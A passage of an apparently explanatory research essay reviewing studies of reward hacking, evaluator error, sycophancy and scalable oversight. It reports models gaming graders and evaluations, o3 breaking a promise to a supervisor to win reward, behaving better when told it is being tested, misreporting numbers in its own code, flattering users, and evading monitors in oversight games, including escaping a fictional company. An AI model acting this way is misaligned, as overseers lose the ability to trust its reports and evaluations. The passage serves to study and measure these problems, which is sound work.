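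More recent models still metagame. Forkast, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI found more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra distinguishes metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines an evaluation's result. Oversight gaming is more useful to count, although OpenAI still has to find it in what the model writes.

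### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can avoid relying on the chain of thought by changing the model's beliefs and watching what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained copies of o3 on thousands of invented documents. For some copies, the documents described company leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. For others, the documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by using that tool.

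| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents, so the documents about finishing the task didn't make it dishonest. It did become honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty.

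The researchers ran similar tests with harmless matters of programming style. As training went on, the grader's supposed preferences increasingly influenced the model when they conflicted with the preferences of users or company leaders, or with European law. Its behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. This suggests training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to any authority in a document. The evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the model in other ways.

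As further evidence, the researchers cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5, a commercial model, had internal representations related to its grader. When Anthropic suppressed these representations during training, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The representations had therefore been helping it earn reward, even when it wrote nothing about graders.

### Which kind of knowledge matters most

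A model of the individual matters most when users rate their own conversations. It makes a system little more persuasive on average, but it lets the system give harmful answers only to the few users who will reward them. It is almost useless when the rater is a paid annotator the system can't identify, and the system then has to rely on information about people in general. Using that information can make answers less accurate even when deception isn't the goal, as the persuasion experiments show.

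Knowledge of the grading process probably matters most for current models, and it has the strongest evidence. When invented documents described the grader and the company's leaders as wanting opposite things, the late version of o3 usually did what the grader supposedly wanted. Knowledge of the grading process also determines how a model can use its other knowledge. A chatbot may know that a user wants flattery and that a doctor would object, but to win approval it has to know which of them will grade its answer.

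The strongest evidence, though, comes from automatic graders and reward models. Researchers could run the same kind of experiment on human evaluators by teaching two copies of a model opposite claims about what annotators tend to overlook, then counting how many of each copy's errors real annotators miss.

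## Does the gap grow or shrink as models improve?

In a new generation of AI systems, the reward model usually predicts people's ratings more accurately, and the policy both solves more tasks and predicts people better. In the earlier worked example, evaluators accepted fewer errors as skill at the task increased, but more as skill at predicting evaluators increased. Comparing an old system with a new one mixes these effects, so accepted errors could become rarer even as the remaining ones become more convincing.

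On a fixed set of tasks, the gap must eventually shrink if systems keep getting better at them, because evaluators can't accept more errors than a system makes. Suppose a system fails 40% of its tasks and evaluators accept half of the failures, so accepted errors make up 20% of tasks. A successor that fails 15% produces fewer accepted errors even if evaluators accept every one. But people give more capable systems harder work, and the failure rate on that work may still be 40%. If evaluators then accept a larger share of the failures, the gap widens.

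### Larger reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy optimizes a reward model too hard. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human, and its scores counted as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

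They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With both, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from the starting model's, the curves are

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

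reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly overoptimization reduces them. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the score peaks when picking the best of about 150 answers, and picking the best of 22,000 loses a quarter of that peak gain. Halving β doubles both the peak score and the d at which it occurs. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

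Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall after the peak, since it would only make the gold score rise more slowly. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model helped no more than stopping the process earlier would have.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization and reached higher gold scores. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The formula also suggests that collecting new comparisons as the policy changes would help. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* presents a newer law that also accounts for the amount of preference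 data. It closely fits experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

These results are good news about the reward model's error, but they don't measure the evaluator's error, because the experiment treats the gold model's preferences as correct by definition. If the gold model prefers a convincing wrong answer to a plain right one, the experiment scores the wrong answer as better, and a proxy that learns this preference counts as more accurate. In the earlier notation, the experiment sets R-human equal to R*. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation and give the simulated robot hand as an example of the kind of error they left out.

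The researchers also compared two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the difference between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. This is modest evidence that general capability doesn't by itself make a policy better at exploiting a reward model. With only two sizes, though, the researchers could have missed a trend, and they warn that their laws may no longer hold once policies can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

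### Errors that people would not share

Current reward models make some errors that no person would make. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for such errors in Skywork-V2-8B, which was then the top model on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They used one language model to suggest features that the reward model might overrate, and others to rewrite answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. They counted a feature as a bias if it raised the reward model's score but made the answer worse according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stood in for human judges. Of 17 candidates, 10 met this standard on new prompts.

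The most surprising finding was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it almost by accident, after a typo in one sample answer led the language model to suggest spelling mistakes as a feature, then repeated words, then extra spaces.

Another bias favored invented details about events that never happened. Adding such details raised the score by about 2.5 points, which in the Bradley–Terry formula means a 93% chance of preferring the fabricated version. Claude, used as a judge, preferred it only about 16% of the time, but that doesn't show whether paid raters would also catch the fabrication. A model that predicted people better would lose the bias toward triple spaces, since any reader would notice them, but it might keep the bias toward invented details, because made-up quotations fooled the hurried evaluators in the experiment by Wen and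 colleagues.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found much larger errors in the same reward model. They trained a language model to get high scores, but scrambled its vocabulary before the text reached the reward model, so every answer was nonsense.

| Text given to the reward model | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
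| Random text | −3.4 | 0% |
| Optimized nonsense, first scrambling method | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Optimized nonsense, second scrambling method | 43.8 | 100% |

The reward model gave random text low scores, so it doesn't simply overrate anything unfamiliar. The attack had to search for nonsense that scored highly. An ordinary policy is unlikely to produce such text, because it starts from readable answers and developers usually penalize it for drifting from them. Still, a reward model can top a public ranking and make enormous errors on text that the ranking doesn't include.

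As reward models improve, errors like these should become rarer, and the errors that remain will increasingly be ones that people share.

### Whether stronger students copy a weaker supervisor

As policies become more capable than the people who train them, they could either learn what their supervisors meant or copy their supervisors' mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They then calculated

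share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the student achieves when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A perfect copy of the supervisor would recover none of it.

| Task | Share recovered | Effect of a larger student |
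|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% with a supervisor close to the student's size | Falls |
| Predicting people's ratings of ChatGPT's answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but they did worst on the task closest to RLHF. They also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, agreeing with them more often than the supervisors were right. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell within the first pass through the data, as the student began to learn the supervisor's errors.

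However, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports the same trend. Burns and colleagues strengthened the effect by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers when they contradicted the labels. On the language questions, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student.

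This is some of the best evidence that general capability narrows the gap, but it may not carry over to human supervisors. A large language model probably has no ready-made way to predict a small one's mistakes. But Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behavior well, which could make a human supervisor much easier to copy than the small models in these experiments. Their early tests with artificial errors fit this concern, since students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate. If a policy gets better at both the task and predicting people, the gap could therefore shrink more slowly as models get larger, or even grow.

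The students also learned only from labels. They never searched for answers that the supervisor would approve of, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when optimization rewards convincing mistakes.

### Sycophancy and model size

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used automatically generated tests to measure sycophancy in models of different sizes. As *From Preference Data to Personalization* recounts, they found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. This result bears on human modeling because large models that had never received human ratings also agreed with users. These models can't have learned that agreement wins approval. They predict how a text will continue, and in human writing an agreeable reply often follows a stated opinion.

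Later findings differed on where sycophancy comes from. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez's 2022 study found RLHF neither added to sycophancy nor removed it. Jerry Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that sycophancy grew with model size in Google's PaLM models before any instruction tuning. That same year, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's models and found little or no sycophancy until after instruction tuning.

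Yao and colleagues suspected that these studies were mixing two things, how strongly a user's claim influences a model and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B." For each question they measured

lead = log(probability of the model's own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

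and counted how much of the lead the sentence took away. If a model starts with a lead of 2 and the sentence removes 1.5, the model keeps its answer. With a starting lead of 1, it would have switched, although the influence was the same. A model that switches less often may therefore just be more confident.

Before any instruction tuning or training on preferences, every model already gave weight to claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to a source described as unreliable. But these models mostly kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." After further training, every model gave in more often. When the user's objection named another answer, most of the trained models dropped firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

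So models learn from text whom people tend to believe, and later training teaches them to back down. The result for firmly held answers makes it less likely that skill at the task will solve the problem, because a model that knows the right answer may still abandon it. All of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether larger models back down more.

### Sycophancy in newer models

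Sycophancy doesn't seem to have grown steadily as models have become more capable. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In each request, the user was leaning toward one side of a decision. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024.

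In the same study, 1,500 people made decisions with or without a chatbot that was about as sycophantic as the average model. On questions with a right answer, those who used the chatbot made smaller errors. Its advice was slanted but also contained useful facts. We therefore can't tell from measurements of sycophancy alone whether people accept more errors. People also rated a deliberately more sycophantic version as slightly less useful, so approval doesn't always rise with flattery.

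Newer models can resist one form of pressure and give in to another. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), Parikh asked 106 models about choices with two reasonable options, such as names for a cat. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when asked the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Most other model families showed a similar change. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

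If newer models had learned to ignore what users want to hear, they should have resisted both. Parikh notes that a model may look cured on a fixed test if developers trained it on requests of the same form. The size of the change also depended on how the neutral question was worded. Newer models are usually more capable as well as differently trained, so the results can't separate the effects of capability and training. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, a 2026 study of models from around 2024, found that they agreed less often than models in the ChatGPT-3.5 era but refused to take a side more often.

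Developers report progress on their own tests. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, and its more capable Opus and Mythos models as better aligned still. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported, but also tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. In July, Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behavior.

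These scores are harder to compare across generations if newer models are better at recognizing tests. In its audits, Anthropic checks a model's internal activity for signs that the model is treating the situation as a test and that this affects a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such signs in 32% of conversations for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. As cheema points out, Anthropic hasn't said whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse.

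A small experiment suggests that models can look better when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task they could cheat on. When the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts, compared with 34% otherwise. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 53% and 57%. The experiment used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

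On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. peralice at first thought some of the recorded cases were mistakes by the automatic grader, because the model's account of its work was convincing. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. This is an anecdote, but it is what we would expect if errors became both rarer and more convincing. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study measuring what share of each generation's errors human evaluators accept.

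### When the overseer falls behind

Evaluators can use newer AI systems too, so what matters is how quickly oversight improves compared with the systems being overseen. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games in which one model, the Guard, tries to catch or judge another, the Houdini. They gave each model separate ratings for its skill in the two roles, using the Elo system from chess:

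chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

The Guard wins half the time if the ratings are equal, and about 9% of the time if the Houdini leads by 400 points. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena.

| Game | The Guard's job | Houdinis with higher general ratings | Guards with higher general ratings |
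|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Do better | Do better, by a larger margin |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Do about the same | Do better |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Do much better | Do slightly better |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Do about the same | Do better |

General capability therefore favored the overseer in three of the four games. The exception was backdoor code, where stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a hidden flaw that worked. Once they had one, they were no more likely to get it past the Guard, so their advantage came from better programming rather than better deception.

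A Guard that is much weaker than the Houdini can get help from models in between. The Guard first checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks the next one, and so on. The chain works only if every check succeeds, so three checks that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of checks for a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general rating. With that number of checks, the estimated chance of success was 9.4% in wargames, 10.0% in backdoor code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time.

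These results are about general capability, and only indirectly about a model's ability to predict its judge. The researchers told the models to deceive rather than training them to. Their measure of capability also includes some skill at pleasing people, because Chatbot Arena's ratings come from visitors' votes.

For human evaluators, the Houdini's improvement matters most, since people don't become more capable with each generation of models. If the same trends held against a human Guard, a person without AI help would do worse against stronger Houdinis in Mafia and backdoor code, but not in debate or wargames. Mafia depends more than the other games on working out what other players believe. Stronger Houdinis played it better, which hints that general capability can bring skill at misleading a judge, even though the Guards in the experiment improved faster.
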